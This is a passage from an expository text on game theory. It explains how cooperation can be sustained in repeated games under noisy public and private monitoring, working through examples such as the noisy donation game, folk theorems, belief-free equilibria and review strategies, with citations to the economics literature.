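The noisy donation game can be solved by hand if both players always take the same action as each other and never randomise individually, although they may use a public coin toss. Their equilibrium payoffs then form an interval from 0, the payoff from permanent defection, to a maximum v.

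Suppose the players cooperate in the first round, with continuation payoffs g after a good signal and b after a bad one. Defecting gains 1 now and raises the chance of a bad signal from 0.1 to 0.2. Neither player will defect if

0.1δ(g - b) ≥ 1 - δ.

A player who cooperates gets

2(1 - δ) + δg - 0.1δ(g - b).

The last term is the expected loss from being punished after bad luck. By the condition above, it is at least 1 - δ. Since g is at most v, this gives v ≤ 2(1 - δ) + δv - (1 - δ), which simplifies to v ≤ 1. Defecting in the first round would not help, because the players would then get at most δv.

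The best symmetric payoff is therefore 1, half of what mutual cooperation would pay without punishments. A player who defects is only twice as likely to see a bad signal as one who cooperates. Any punishment that costs a defector an extra 1 per round must then cost a cooperator 1 per round as well. In Wolitzky's general formula, which uses the probabilities of a bad signal, the payoff is

2 - 0.1/(0.2 - 0.1) = 1.

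The loss depends mainly on how often the signal is bad when both players cooperate. If that happened 1% of the time instead of 10%, the best symmetric payoff would be about 1.95.

To reach a payoff of 1, the gap between g and b must equal (1 - δ)/(0.1δ). The largest possible gap, between the best and worst equilibrium payoffs, is 1, so δ must be at least 10/11. Above this, the payoff no longer depends on δ. More patient players can let cooperation end less often, but they lose more when it does end. At δ = 0.95, they switch to permanent defection after about 53% of bad signals, and at δ = 0.99 after about 10%.

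The iterative procedure gives the same answers. Among symmetric payoffs, it starts with the interval from 0 to 2. At δ = 0.95, the top of the interval after n steps is 1 + 0.95ⁿ, which approaches 1. At δ = 0.9, deterrence needs a payoff gap of about 1.11. The top is 1 + 0.9ⁿ for the first 21 steps, when it reaches about 1.109 and the interval becomes too short to contain that gap. The players can then only defect, and the interval shrinks by a tenth with each step toward 0.

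No perfect public equilibrium gives each player a payoff of exactly 2 at any δ below 1. By Levin's argument, an average of 2 would require both players to cooperate in every round after every possible signal. The signals would then have no consequences, so each player would defect. In this game, the payoff also does not approach 2 as the players become more patient.

Treating the players unequally doesn't raise the total. Cavounidis and colleagues calculate that without randomised actions, even very patient players get at most 2 between them, compared with 4 from constant cooperation. (They call (1, 1) the efficient payoff, but with these payoffs the efficient symmetric outcome is (2, 2).) After a bad signal, the players could transfer future payoffs from player 1 to player 2 instead of destroying them. This would deter player 1 but give player 2 a reason to defect. Transfers can work when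 signals help show who deviated.

### Rewards and punishments at the extremes

In the best symmetric equilibrium at δ = 0.99, a bad signal lowers the continuation payoff from 1 to about 0.9. The players get this value by tossing a weighted public coin to choose between the best equilibrium and the worst. This illustrates the bang-bang property, by which players need only continuation payoffs at the extreme points of the equilibrium payoff set, those that are not weighted averages of other payoffs in the set.

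With a public coin, players don't need intermediate payoffs, since they can replace any of them with a lottery over extreme payoffs that has the same average. Abreu and colleagues proved that the coin is unnecessary if the signal varies continuously. Firms that see an exact market price, for example, can start a price war after some low prices and not others, which has the same effect as a coin toss. With only a few possible signals and no coin, players may need intermediate payoffs.

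Under certain conditions, the extremes are also necessary in equilibria that maximise a weighted sum of the players' payoffs, according to a 1992 passage by Pearce quoted in *Bang-bang rewards* (2010).

The property is most useful for symmetric equilibria, whose payoffs form an interval with only two ends. The players then only have to decide how likely each signal is to move them from the best equilibrium to the worst. When payoffs are unequal, the set of equilibrium payoffs can have many extreme points, so the property simplifies the problem much less.

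A public coin also ensures that the set of equilibrium payoffs never shrinks as players become more patient. Wolitzky explains that more patient players can keep an old equilibrium payoff by using the coin to ignore the signal some of the time, which offsets the greater weight they put on the future.

A particular strategy can still stop being an equilibrium when δ rises. In Levin's example, players cooperate after a good signal and defect after a bad one. Suppose cooperating costs 1 and gives the other player 2, and the chance of a good signal is 0.9 if both cooperate, 0.4 if one does and 0.1 if neither does. The strategy is then an equilibrium only for δ between about 0.77 and 0.91. Less patient players would defect even after a good signal, and more patient players would cooperate even after a bad one. Cooperating then makes a good signal more likely, which would end the punishment.

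### Defecting occasionally to make signals more informative

Players can do slightly better in the noisy donation game by sometimes defecting at random. Cavounidis and colleagues find that this raises the best symmetric payoff for very patient players from 1 to (7 - √15)/3, or about 1.04.

The improvement comes from the very low chance of a good signal when both players defect. Defecting lowers the chance of a good signal from 0.9 to 0.8 if the other player cooperates, but from 0.8 to 0.1 if the other player defects. A player's defection is therefore easier to detect when there is a small chance that the other player is defecting too.

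Suppose each player cooperates with probability x. Defecting then lowers the chance of a good signal by 0.7 - 0.6x on average, and a player who cooperates sees a bad signal with probability 0.2 - 0.1x. To be willing to randomise, players must be indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so the punishment has to cancel the gain of 1 from defecting exactly. The average payoff is then

3x - 1 - (0.2 - 0.1x)/(0.7 - 0.6x).

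The first term, 3x - 1, is a cooperating player's payoff in the round, and the fraction is the expected loss from punishment. At x = 1 the formula gives 2 - 1 = 1, as before. It is highest when x is about 0.95, where the payoff in the round is about 1.85 but the expected loss falls to 0.81, which leaves 1.04.

Defecting 5% of the time also makes cooperation possible at a lower δ, about 0.88 instead of 0.91. But the punishment that keeps players exactly indifferent between cooperating and defecting depends on δ, so the equilibrium is fragile if they are unsure of δ.

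### Experiments with noisy signals

Aoyagi and Fréchette (2008), in *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, tested the theory with a repeated prisoner's dilemma in the laboratory. Participants earned less as the public signal became noisier, as the theory implies. They earned less than the theoretical maximum when there was little noise but more than it when there was a lot, so they cooperated even where the incentive to do so was too weak according to the theory. The researchers also estimated which strategies participants used, assuming that they switched between cooperation and punishment when the signal crossed a threshold. The best-fitting version used only the most recent signal.

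*The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* reports another experiment, which kept the stage game the same and varied what participants could see. Participants sustained cooperation whether their information was perfect, noisy and public, or noisy and private, but they used different strategies in each case.

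## How much information cooperation needs

With joint punishments, players in the noisy donation game lose half of the payoff they could get from cooperation. Most of this loss disappears if the signal also gives some indication of who is to blame, because the suspect can then give up some future payoff to the other player.

### Moving payoffs instead of destroying them

Suppose that after each round both players see one of three signals: a clear one, or weak evidence against one of them.

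| Actions | Clear | Evidence against 1 | Evidence against 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both cooperate | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Only player 1 defects | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Only player 2 defects | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Both defect | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

This evidence is poor, since a player who always cooperates still comes under suspicion in one round out of ten. If the players could only punish both at once, they could not cooperate at all. Deterring player 1 would require punishing both players after evidence against player 1, which would lower each player's average payoff by 1 per round. Deterring player 2 would lower it by another 1, reducing the payoff from 2 to 0.

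Now suppose that the suspect's continuation payoff falls by t and the other player's rises by t. Players who cooperate lose t as often as they gain it, so the transfers cost them nothing on average. A player who defects loses t with probability 0.2 and gains it with probability 0.1, an expected loss of 0.1t. This deters defection when

0.1δt ≥ 1 - δ.

At δ = 0.99 a transfer of about 0.1 is enough, and at δ = 0.999 about 0.01.

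The players can't get exactly 2 each this way, because (2, 2) is a corner of the feasible set. From there, player 2 can gain at most 1/3 for every 1 that player 1 gives up. But patient players can get as close to 2 each as they like. The proof uses a rounded set of payoffs just inside the feasible region, with transfers along the tangent line at each point on its boundary. These transfers overshoot the set slightly, but as δ rises, they shrink in proportion to 1 - δ and the overshoot shrinks in proportion to (1 - δ)².

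The current round's payoff is also slightly above the target, so the continuation payoffs can average slightly below it. This moves them inwards by an amount proportional to 1 - δ, which exceeds the overshoot once δ is close enough to 1. Every continuation payoff then lies inside the set, so the set is self-generating.

### Signals that identify the deviator

In *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994) turned this idea into a folk theorem. Their central condition is that for some combinations of actions, no deviation by one player produces the same signal probabilities as a deviation by another. They state it using the rows of a table like the one above. For a given set of agreed actions, the table has one row of signal probabilities for each action that a player could take while the others keep to the agreement.

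- **Individual full rank** holds for a player if none of that player's rows is a weighted sum of the others, with negative weights allowed. Any change in how the player acts, including a change in how the player randomises, then changes the signal probabilities.
- **Pairwise full rank** holds for two players if the same is true of their rows taken together, counting the row for the agreed actions only once.

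If the players have agreed to cooperate, the relevant rows are the first three in the table. None of them is a weighted sum of the other two, so pairwise full rank holds. In the earlier example with the good-or-bad signal, individual full rank held because a defection changed the probabilities, but pairwise full rank failed because the probabilities were the same whichever player defected. With two players and two actions each, pairwise full rank requires three independent rows, so there must be at least three signals.

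Pairwise full rank combines individual full rank with pairwise identifiability, which requires only that the players can distinguish one player's deviations from another's. In Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin's *Erratum*, which corrects a step in the proof, this means that the rank of the combined table equals the sum of the two players' separate ranks minus 1. The correction also makes the role of transfers explicit. For any non-zero weights β₁ and β₂, the players must be able to support the agreed actions with changes in continuation payoffs that satisfy

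β₁w₁ + β₂w₂ = 0

after every signal. The weights allow for transfers in which one player gains more or less than the other gives up.

The blog memo *Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (Econometrica 1994)* (2005) distinguishes three versions of the theorem. Patient players can sustain any payoffs that are better for everyone than some equilibrium of the stage game if pairwise identifiability holds at every combination of non-random actions, or if pairwise full rank holds at just one combination of actions, which may involve randomising. Adding individual full rank at every combination of non-random actions is enough to sustain all payoffs above the minmax level. In the donation game, the minmax payoff equals the payoff from mutual defection, so the equilibrium and minmax thresholds are the same.

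The second version covers almost all games with at least as many possible signals as any two players have actions combined. Noise alone therefore doesn't prevent very patient players from cooperating almost fully.

### A partnership that stays inefficient

Radner, Myerson and Maskin (1986), in *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting*, showed what happens when there are too few signals. Two partners each choose how much effort to put into a project. The probability of success is the sum of their efforts, capped at 1, and success pays each partner 1. An effort of a costs qa², where q is a constant. The partners see only whether the project succeeded.

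When q = 2.8, each partner gets about 0.27 in the one-shot equilibrium and would get 0.36 with the best equal efforts. In the repeated game, the partners' average payoff cannot exceed 0.30 in any equilibrium, however close δ is to 1. They can reach 0.30 if each puts in an effort of 0.5, which makes success certain, and both revert to the one-shot equilibrium forever after any failure. The best equal effort is about 0.36, but the partners work harder than that because a failure then proves that somebody shirked, so they never punish each other by mistake. When q is 3 or more, this extra effort is so burdensome that repetition doesn't raise the average payoff.

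The reason is that both partners must be rewarded at the same time for success, as well as punished for failure. For their payoffs to average V₁ and V₂, payoffs that are better for both must be feasible, so the average has to stay well inside the feasible set. Radner and colleagues contrast this with an employer whose actions everyone can see and an employee whose effort nobody can see. Only the employee needs incentives, so the employer can pay for the rewards and collect the penalties, and patient players can come close to full efficiency.

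The 1994 paper attributes the partners' inefficiency to having few possible outcomes compared with the number of possible effort levels. It attributes the inefficient price wars of Green and Porter's cartel to the firms always treating each other symmetrically. According to a passage quoted in the memo, allowing even slightly asymmetric equilibria restores the folk theorem.

Public strategies are also part of the problem. *Private Strategy and Efficiency* studies a version of the partnership with a limited number of effort levels, and constructs an equilibrium in which each partner also bases their behaviour on their own past efforts, which the other partner can't see. This equilibrium gives the partners more than the best symmetric public one.

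### Acting more often

These results assume that the signal stays equally informative as δ approaches 1. But δ can also rise because the players act more often, and then each period produces less evidence of what they did. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) separates the effects of three changes that are equivalent when players see every action: a lower interest rate, shorter periods and faster reporting of results. With imperfect monitoring, a lower interest rate always increases the scope for cooperation, but shorter periods and faster reporting reduce it when the interest rate is already low.

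The donation game shows why. Let the payoffs be annual rates, and suppose the players choose an action at the start of each period and keep to it until the next. They punish jointly, so patient players can get at most

2 - p/(q - p),

where p is the chance of a punishment if both cooperate and q is now the chance if one defects.

Suppose first that the signals are bad news. Accidents happen once a year on average if both players cooperate and three times a year if one defects. When periods are very short, two accidents almost never fall in the same period, so the players can respond only to single accidents. A single accident is three times as likely if someone defects, so the best payoff is 2 - 1/(3 - 1) = 1.5. With periods of a year, the players can instead punish only after a year with four or more accidents. This happens in 2% of years if both cooperate and 35% if one defects, and their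 payoff is about 1.94.

Now suppose the signals are good news, with three successes a year if both players cooperate and one if a player defects. The worst sign is a period without success. With year-long periods, this has a probability of 5% if both cooperate and 37% if one defects, so the players can get a payoff of 1.84. With half-year periods, they can get 1.42. In a single month, a lack of success is very weak evidence of defection, because it has a probability of 78% even if both cooperate and 92% if one defects. If periods are shorter than about ten and a half weeks, the players can't cooperate at all. Frequent action therefore does much more damage to cooperation when the signals are good news than when they are bad news.

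Many signals, such as prices, fluctuate continuously. In 2007 Yuliy Sannikov and Andrzej Skrzypacz proved that collusion can then become impossible if firms act frequently enough. Suppose the donation-game players watch a randomly fluctuating total, and a full year of defection by one player lowers it by one standard deviation of a year's noise. With one-year periods, they could punish after any result at least two standard deviations below average and get about 1.83. With one-day periods, a defection lowers the day's result by only about 0.05 standard deviations of a day's noise. To do better than permanent defection, the players would have to punish only results so bad that chance alone produces one in about 100 trillion days, and a threat that remote wouldn't deter anyone at a realistic interest rate.

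In *Repeated Games with Many Players*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) explain the result by comparing two rates of growth. When players are rewarded and punished together, their patience, measured by 1/(1 - δ), must grow exponentially with the variance of the noise. Shortening the periods increases patience only in proportion to that variance. Waiting for annual totals would not solve the problem if players still saw daily results, because a player could safely defect for the rest of the year after a good start.

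### A bound on incentives

How much patience can make up for poor information? Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, answer this with a single inequality that holds in every Nash equilibrium. For any player and any way of deviating, such as defecting whenever the player is supposed to cooperate,

deviation gain ≤ √[δ/(1 - δ) × detectability × payoff variance].

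The deviation gain is how much more the player would earn per round by deviating, ignoring any effect on later play. All the terms are averages over the course of play, with earlier rounds weighted more heavily, as in the average discounted payoff.

Detectability measures how much the deviation changes the signal probabilities. For each signal, take the change in its probability, square it and divide by its original probability, then add up the results. In the three-signal table, a defection from mutual cooperation gives

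0.1²/0.8 + 0.1²/0.1 = 0.1125.

Payoff variance is the variance of the player's one-round payoff across the actions actually played. It matters because players can only be rewarded and punished if their payoffs vary. Constant cooperation would make the variance 0, so the inequality rules it out in every Nash equilibrium, public or not.

The proof starts from the fact that continuation payoffs must vary enough with the signals to deter deviation. Because players discount the future, the resulting differences in payoff must come fairly soon, so they must contribute to the variance of one-round payoffs, which is limited. Earlier bounds allowed incentives to grow in proportion to 1/(1 - δ), but this bound allows them to grow only in proportion to the square root of 1/(1 - δ). The players could make a great deal depend on the signal in one round, but less would then depend on the signals in other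 rounds.

Sugaya and Wolitzky apply the inequality to a donation game in which cooperating costs 1 and gives the other player 2, so that mutual cooperation pays 1 each. A separate public signal reports each player's action correctly with probability π. The players' average payoff can then exceed 1/2 only if it is no more than

1 - (1/5) × (1 - δ)/δ × π(1 - π)/(2π - 1)².

If the signals are right 60% of the time and δ is 0.9, the limit is about 0.87. If they are right only 51% of the time, the same limit requires a δ of about 0.999, which makes 1 - δ about a hundred times smaller.

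The inequality covers both public and private signals, and it would still hold if a neutral mediator collected all the signals and told each player what to do. But it doesn't account for how well the signals identify which player deviated. At mutual cooperation, the good-or-bad signal has a detectability of 0.111, almost the same as the three-signal version. Yet very patient players can get nearly 2 each with three signals and only about half that with two.

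Sugaya and Wolitzky also prove a near converse. Suppose each player's action produces its own independent public signal, and no signal is extremely rare compared with 1 - δ. If the detectability of every deviation is large enough relative to 1 - δ, players can sustain almost any payoffs that are better for everyone than stage-game equilibrium. Apart from constant factors, cooperation therefore depends on the ratio of detectability to 1 - δ. The constants can be large. In a version of the example with very short periods, an average payoff of 0.9 requires a ratio of at least 2, but the proof guarantees that payoff only once the ratio reaches about 340.

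This ratio hardly changes when players act more often if the signal fluctuates continuously, because halving the length of a period halves both detectability and 1 - δ. A lower interest rate raises the ratio. In 2010 Sannikov and Skrzypacz proved a folk theorem for two players who act very frequently and are very patient. This doesn't contradict their earlier result, because separate signals about each player allow transfers, whereas joint punishments destroy payoffs.

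### Large groups

In a group, one signal may have to provide incentives for everybody. This needn't be a problem if nobody makes mistakes. Sugaya and Wolitzky give an example in which the players learn only whether everyone cooperated. Since any single defection changes the signal, this one bit can sustain cooperation in a group of any size. But if each of 1,000 players fails by accident 1% of the time, everyone succeeds in only about one round in 23,000, so a deliberate defection almost never changes the signal.

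The channel capacity, C, is the information-theory term for the most that a signal can reveal, here about the players' individual results. When accidents are independent across players, the amounts a signal reveals about each player separately add up to at most C. In a group of N players, it therefore reveals at most C/N about the average player. By the 2023 inequality, if C/N is far below 1 - δ, cooperation is impossible, in the sense that the average player has almost nothing to gain by deviating in a single round.

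A market price rounded to one of 1,024 levels carries at most 10 bits, whether it comes from ten firms or 10,000. To sustain cooperation, 1/(1 - δ) must then grow at least in proportion to the number of firms. The same applies to the state of a shared fishery or the output of a team. By contrast, when a platform rates every seller separately, the ratings can carry more information as the number of sellers grows, so a larger group need not be more patient.

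The theorem concerns the average player, so a few individuals may still have strong incentives. If one seller serves thousands of buyers and only the seller is tempted to cheat, a signal about the seller alone is enough to sustain cooperation.

Random auditing shows that the condition is close to the best possible. Suppose that in each round everyone learns each player's result with a small probability, independently of the others. Capacity is then roughly proportional to the number of players audited. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that a folk theorem holds when C/N is large compared with (1 - δ) log N, so the necessary and sufficient conditions differ only by a factor of log N. This factor grows slowly, doubling when a group grows from 1,000 to a million.

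The construction divides the game into long blocks of rounds. Each player accumulates rewards and penalties based only on audits of their own results, and these determine payoffs in the next block. A player with extremely bad or good luck may reach the limit of the penalties or rewards that the next block can deliver, and everyone then has to change their behaviour for the rest of the current block. This is more likely to happen to at least one player in a larger group, which accounts for the factor log N.

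Collective punishment works far worse in a large group. If everyone's continuation payoffs must rise and fall together, as in a price war, 1/(1 - δ) has to grow almost exponentially with the number of players, even if they can see every individual result perfectly. The best joint punishment starts when too few players succeed, and in a large group one player's defection has very little effect on whether that happens. As with daily results in the donation game, only an extremely rare punishment could deter defection without using up the gains from cooperation.

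Existing cartels and communities seem to punish individual rule-breakers rather than the whole group. The Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers organises more than 7,000 producers and monitors their individual sales. Those who break its rules can have their syrup impounded, face fines and eventually lose their farms. Sugaya and Wolitzky see no sign that the producers comply for fear of a price war. They suggest testing in experiments whether targeted penalties still outperform collective ones when a large group has little information about its members.

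## Cooperation when each player sees a different signal

Firms that all see the same price can start a price war at the same moment. Many relationships lack a shared signal like this. In 1964 the economist George Stigler described cartels whose members could offer secret discounts to individual customers. A rival would notice only a fall in its own sales, which might also come from weak demand, and no other firm would see those sales. Aoyagi (2005) identifies the essential difficulty as the lack of a coordination device, since the players see no common event that they could all use as the cue to start punishing.

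In the donation game, for example, suppose each player gets a private signal, good or bad, of what the other did. Each signal is wrong with probability ε, and the two players' errors are independent. The examples below use ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.9. Payoffs again depend only on a player's own action and signal. The benefit a player gets from the other is about 3.17 after a good signal and about −0.17 after a bad one, so it averages 3 if the other cooperated and 0 if not.

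### Why a player would ignore a bad signal

Suppose both players use grim trigger, and player 1 sees a bad signal in the first round. Grim trigger starts with cooperation, so player 1 knows the signal is an error. Player 1 also cooperated, so player 2 has probably seen a good signal and expects cooperation to continue. From then on, player 1's average payoff is about 0.30 from defecting forever, as grim trigger requires, and about 1.05 from continuing as though the signal had been good.

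Player 1 will therefore ignore the signal, and so would player 2 in the same position. But if neither player responds to first-round signals, defecting in the first round goes unpunished, so both will defect. Under public monitoring, players also know that a bad signal is just bad luck, but they punish because everyone else is about to do the same, whereas a player who punishes under private monitoring does so alone.

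Bhaskar and van Damme (1997), in *Moral Hazard and Private Monitoring*, illustrate the same problem with two traders who exchange lychees for mangoes. Good fruit sometimes spoils on the way, and each trader sees only the fruit that arrives. They trade twice, and in the second period they could punish bad fruit by refusing to trade. But a trader who sent good fruit and received bad fruit concludes that it spoiled on the way. The trader also expects the other to be happy and to trade again, so refusing would only lose a sale. If the signals are independent and the traders don't randomise, they therefore cannot exchange good fruit in the first period, however rarely it spoils. The argument extends to any known number of periods.

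In 1991 Hitoshi Matsushima turned this kind of reasoning into an anti-folk theorem for infinitely repeated games. He assumed that signals are independent given the players' actions, that players don't randomise, and that they ignore information that doesn't help them predict what the other will do. Under these assumptions, the players can only repeat equilibria of the stage game.

The last assumption turned out to be essential. Matsushima (2001), in *The Folk Theorem with Private Monitoring*, proved a full folk theorem for the prisoner's dilemma with independent signals, even though players still use only pure strategies. A player who is indifferent between two actions can let an uninformative signal decide between them, as a coin toss would. The other player then has a reason to care about that signal. Cooperation is therefore possible with independent private signals, but only if players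 sometimes act on information they have no strict reason to use.

### Starting with a random choice

A bad signal is stronger evidence of defection if the other player might really have defected. In 1997 Tadashi Sekiguchi used this idea to show that players can get close to full cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma when their signals are nearly perfect. Each player begins by choosing at random between grim trigger and permanent defection. After a bad signal, a player suspects that the other chose permanent defection, so punishing is the best response. Bhaskar and van Damme point out that cooperation here requires some chance of defection.

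It is hard to make players indifferent at the start without having them defect too often. At δ = 0.9, long cooperation is so attractive that a player would be indifferent only if the other chose grim trigger with a probability of about 12%. Even then the strategy would not be an equilibrium, because a player who had seen a series of good signals followed by one bad one would still prefer to cooperate, while grim trigger requires defection.

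Grim trigger is too harsh for patient players, so Sekiguchi softened the punishment by splitting the game into several interleaved games. With nine games, rounds 1, 10, 19 and so on form the first, rounds 2, 11, 20 and so on form the second, and play in one game doesn't affect the others. Consecutive rounds of the same game are nine rounds apart, so a discount factor of 0.9 per round becomes 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, within each game.

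Players are then indifferent at the start if each chooses grim trigger with a probability of about 93%. A player wants to cooperate only if at least 93% sure that the other is still cooperating. After a good signal in the first round, a player is 95% sure and continues to cooperate. After a bad signal, the player is 40% sure and defects. Without the random choice at the start, the player would be 95% sure after either signal. The average payoff is about 1.75.

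Bhaskar and van Damme found a similar need for milder punishments. When their traders randomise in the first period, they can achieve some cooperation, but not nearly full cooperation, even as the chance of spoilage goes to zero. They can then get close to full cooperation if they also see a random public event between the two periods, unrelated to the fruit, and sometimes forgive because of it.

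Equilibria of this kind are hard to construct because each player must keep estimating what the other has seen. In the example, two probabilities are enough to check the first round, but every later signal changes the estimate. In games with more actions or less accurate signals, the calculations soon become unmanageable.

### Making beliefs irrelevant

Michele Piccione found a way to avoid these estimates, as did Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki. In a belief-free equilibrium, each player's strategy is optimal whatever the other has privately observed, so neither needs to know what the other saw. Ely and Välimäki showed in *A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1999), published in a journal in 2002 alongside Piccione's article, that simple randomising strategies with a finite number of internal states are enough.

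In the donation game, let each player cooperate in the first round. After that, each cooperates with probability p after a good signal and q after a bad one. Consider player 1's choice in any round. Cooperating costs 1 now. It raises the chance that player 2 sees a good signal from ε to 1 - ε, and so raises the chance that player 2 cooperates next round by (1 - 2ε)(p - q). Player 2's cooperation is worth 3, one round later. Player 1 is therefore indifferent between cooperating and defecting when

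3δ(1 - 2ε)(p - q) = 1.

This condition does not depend on what player 2 has seen so far. Player 2's past signals affect how likely player 2 is to cooperate in the current round, but player 1 can no longer change that, and the effect of player 1's action on the next round is the same whatever those signals were. Player 1 is therefore indifferent after every history and willing to cooperate with the probabilities that make player 2 indifferent too.

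With δ = 0.9, ε = 0.05 and p = 1, the condition gives a q of about 0.59. This is the generous tit-for-tat strategy from the discussion of mistakes, with each player forgiving 59% of bad signals. To find a player's average payoff, it is enough to look at what someone who always cooperates would get, because every other strategy gives the same. The other player sees a bad signal 5% of the time and responds by defecting 41% of the time, so the payoff is

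2 - 0.9 × 3 × 0.05 × 0.41 ≈ 1.94.

When p = 1, the average payoff is 2 - ε/(1 - 2ε), provided the players are patient enough for q to be at least 0. The table shows how the error rate affects the result.

| Error rate ε | Lowest δ that works | Chance of forgiving a bad signal at δ = 0.9 | Average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.34 | 62% | 1.99 |
| 5% | 0.37 | 59% | 1.94 |
| 10% | 0.42 | 54% | 1.88 |
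| 20% | 0.56 | 38% | 1.67 |
| 30% | 0.83 | 7% | 1.25 |

At an error rate of one third, even the harshest version, in which players never forgive, no longer deters defection at any δ below 1. At lower error rates, more patient players are more forgiving but don't get a higher payoff, as with joint punishments after a public signal.

Each player's payoff in this equilibrium depends only on the other player's strategy. By choosing different values of p and q and a different probability of cooperating in the first round, player 2 can set player 1's average payoff anywhere between about 0.06 and 1.94, and player 1 can independently do the same to player 2. More unequal payoffs, such as 2.6 and 0.2, need more elaborate strategies. As ε goes to 0 and δ goes to 1, Ely and Välimäki's equilibria cover every feasible and individually rational payoff in the prisoner's dilemma.

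Ely, Johannes Hörner and Wojciech Olszewski showed in 2005 that belief-free equilibria cover only part of this set in most other games. Requiring a player to be indifferent among several actions in every round limits how punishments can be tailored. The exact indifference is also a weakness. *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria* (Heller, 2017) proves that essentially none of these equilibria is evolutionarily stable. Cavounidis and colleagues show that with independent private signals, prisoner's dilemma strategies that must work at all high discount factors at once can only repeat mutual defection.

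### Judging a long record instead of a single round

In the donation game with ε = 0.05, players lose about 0.056 per round because they react to every bad signal, and most bad signals are errors. They can reduce this loss by reviewing many rounds at once. Roy Radner introduced these review strategies in the 1980s for relationships between an employer and an employee.

Suppose player 2 counts bad signals over a phase of 10,000 rounds. If player 1 always cooperates, there will be 500 on average, with a standard deviation of about 22. Player 2 forgives the first 400 and makes each one after that cost player 1 about 1.11 in later payoffs. A defection saves player 1 a cost of 1 and produces 0.9 more bad signals on average, which cost 1. Player 1 is therefore still indifferent, as in the one-round version. But the expected penalty now comes from about 100 bad signals instead of 500, or 0.011 per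 round instead of 0.056, and the average payoff rises to about 1.99. (This ignores discounting within the phase, so it requires a δ very close to 1.)

Player 2 can't forgive all 500, because then the count would be below the limit in about half of all phases, and bad signals in those phases would carry no penalty. A margin of 100 is more than four standard deviations, so player 1 can be practically certain that every bad signal will count. As phases get longer, the margin can be a smaller fraction of the total, and the loss per round goes to zero.

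Matsushima (2004), in *Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, combined reviews with belief-free play. At the start of each phase, a player is indifferent between a generous strategy, which cooperates throughout, and a harsh one, which defects throughout. A player who saw too many bad signals in the last phase is more likely to choose the harsh strategy, and since both strategies are optimal, punishing does not lower the player's own payoff. This gives a folk theorem for the prisoner's dilemma with independent signals, even very inaccurate ones. At an error rate of 40%, for example, the one-round version fails, but players can still tell cooperation from defection if the phase is long enough.

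Reviews also helped with games other than the prisoner's dilemma. In 2006 Hörner and Olszewski proved the folk theorem for general games with nearly perfect private monitoring by requiring players to be indifferent only at the start of each block of rounds. Within a block, players act on what they believe the others have seen. Because their signals are nearly perfect, these beliefs are usually right, so players can coordinate on harsher punishments, including holding a deviator to the minmax payoff. In 2009 Hörner and Olszewski extended the result to private signals that almost always agree.

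### When players can guess each other's signals

Independence matters because it keeps a player from learning during the review how many bad signals the other has seen. If the same disturbances affect both players' signals, player 1 might see very few bad signals in the first 9,000 rounds and infer that player 2 has also seen few, perhaps only 250. The remaining rounds are then unlikely to bring player 2's total above 400, so player 1 can defect for a while with little risk of punishment.

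Public monitoring is the extreme case of correlated signals, since players then always know the count. Economists had therefore long suspected that reviews would fail when private signals are correlated. Matsushima (2002), in *Repeated Games with Correlated Private Monitoring and Secret Price Cuts*, shows that reviews can still work if the correlation has a single source that nobody observes.

In Stigler's cartel with two firms, booms and recessions affect both firms' sales, so a firm with low sales knows that its rival probably has low sales too. If each firm counted months with low sales, it could guess the other's count. Instead, a firm can count a month as bad with a probability that depends on the exact level of its sales. If there are enough possible sales levels, it can choose these probabilities so that bad months are equally common in booms and recessions as long as the rival keeps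 its price up, but more common if the rival cuts its price. The rival's own sales then contain no information about the firm's count, and the review works as it does with independent signals.

Stigler argued that secret price cuts were the main obstacle to stable cartels. Matsushima's result implies that two sufficiently patient firms can sustain full collusion even if each sees only its own sales and they never communicate. The result requires each firm's signal to have many possible values compared with the number of demand conditions and the number of prices its rival could choose.

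### Letting the players talk

If players can tell each other what they saw, they can base their strategies on the announcements, which everyone hears. The strategies must then also give players a reason to report truthfully. In 1998 Olivier Compte, and separately Michihiro Kandori and Matsushima, used such announcements to prove folk theorems with private monitoring.

Bhaskar and van Damme's fruit traders would not report truthfully, because a complaint about bad fruit would have to lead to a worse outcome in the second period, and every such outcome in their game hurts both traders. A trader who receives bad fruit therefore says nothing, and since neither trader expects complaints, both send bad fruit. Talking doesn't help them if the number of periods is known, however large it is.

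The 1998 theorems avoid this by making a player's future payoff independent of what that player reports. Player 2's report of a bad signal lowers player 1's payoff but leaves player 2's unchanged, so player 2 has no reason to lie. With three or more players, one player's report can determine a transfer between two others. Such transfers need not reduce the players' total payoff, as with public signals that identify a suspect.

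Two players can't involve a third, so each penalty is a loss. If they report after every round, they lose 0.056 per round in the donation game, the same as in the belief-free equilibrium. They can reduce this loss by reporting only after every T rounds and penalizing a player only if all T signals about that player were bad. The penalty that deters a single defection then causes an expected loss of 0.056 over all T rounds instead of in each round.

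This requires very large penalties, because T bad signals in a row are rare when a player cooperates. For T = 2 the penalty must be worth about 22 in one-round payoffs. For T = 3 it must be worth about 444, which is possible only if δ is above about 0.995. The players must also learn nothing about each other's signals while they wait, for the same reason as in a review.

Sugaya (2012), in *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, shows that patient players who can communicate can sustain any payoffs that are better for everyone than some stage-game equilibrium. The signals must satisfy individual full rank, so that every change in a player's behaviour affects what the others observe. McLean, Obara and Postlewaite (2023), in *Uniformly Strict Equilibrium for Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Communication*, look for equilibria in which players strictly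 prefer to tell the truth, since indifferent players would do equally well by lying.

The lysine and vitamin cartels of the 1990s used communication in a similar way. Firms reported their sales to one another, and those that had sold more than their quota compensated those that had sold less. But competition law forbids such contacts, so theorists also wanted to know what firms could do without them. Hörner and Olszewski also objected that announcements bring back the public information whose absence the theory was meant to study.

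### Sugaya's general theorem

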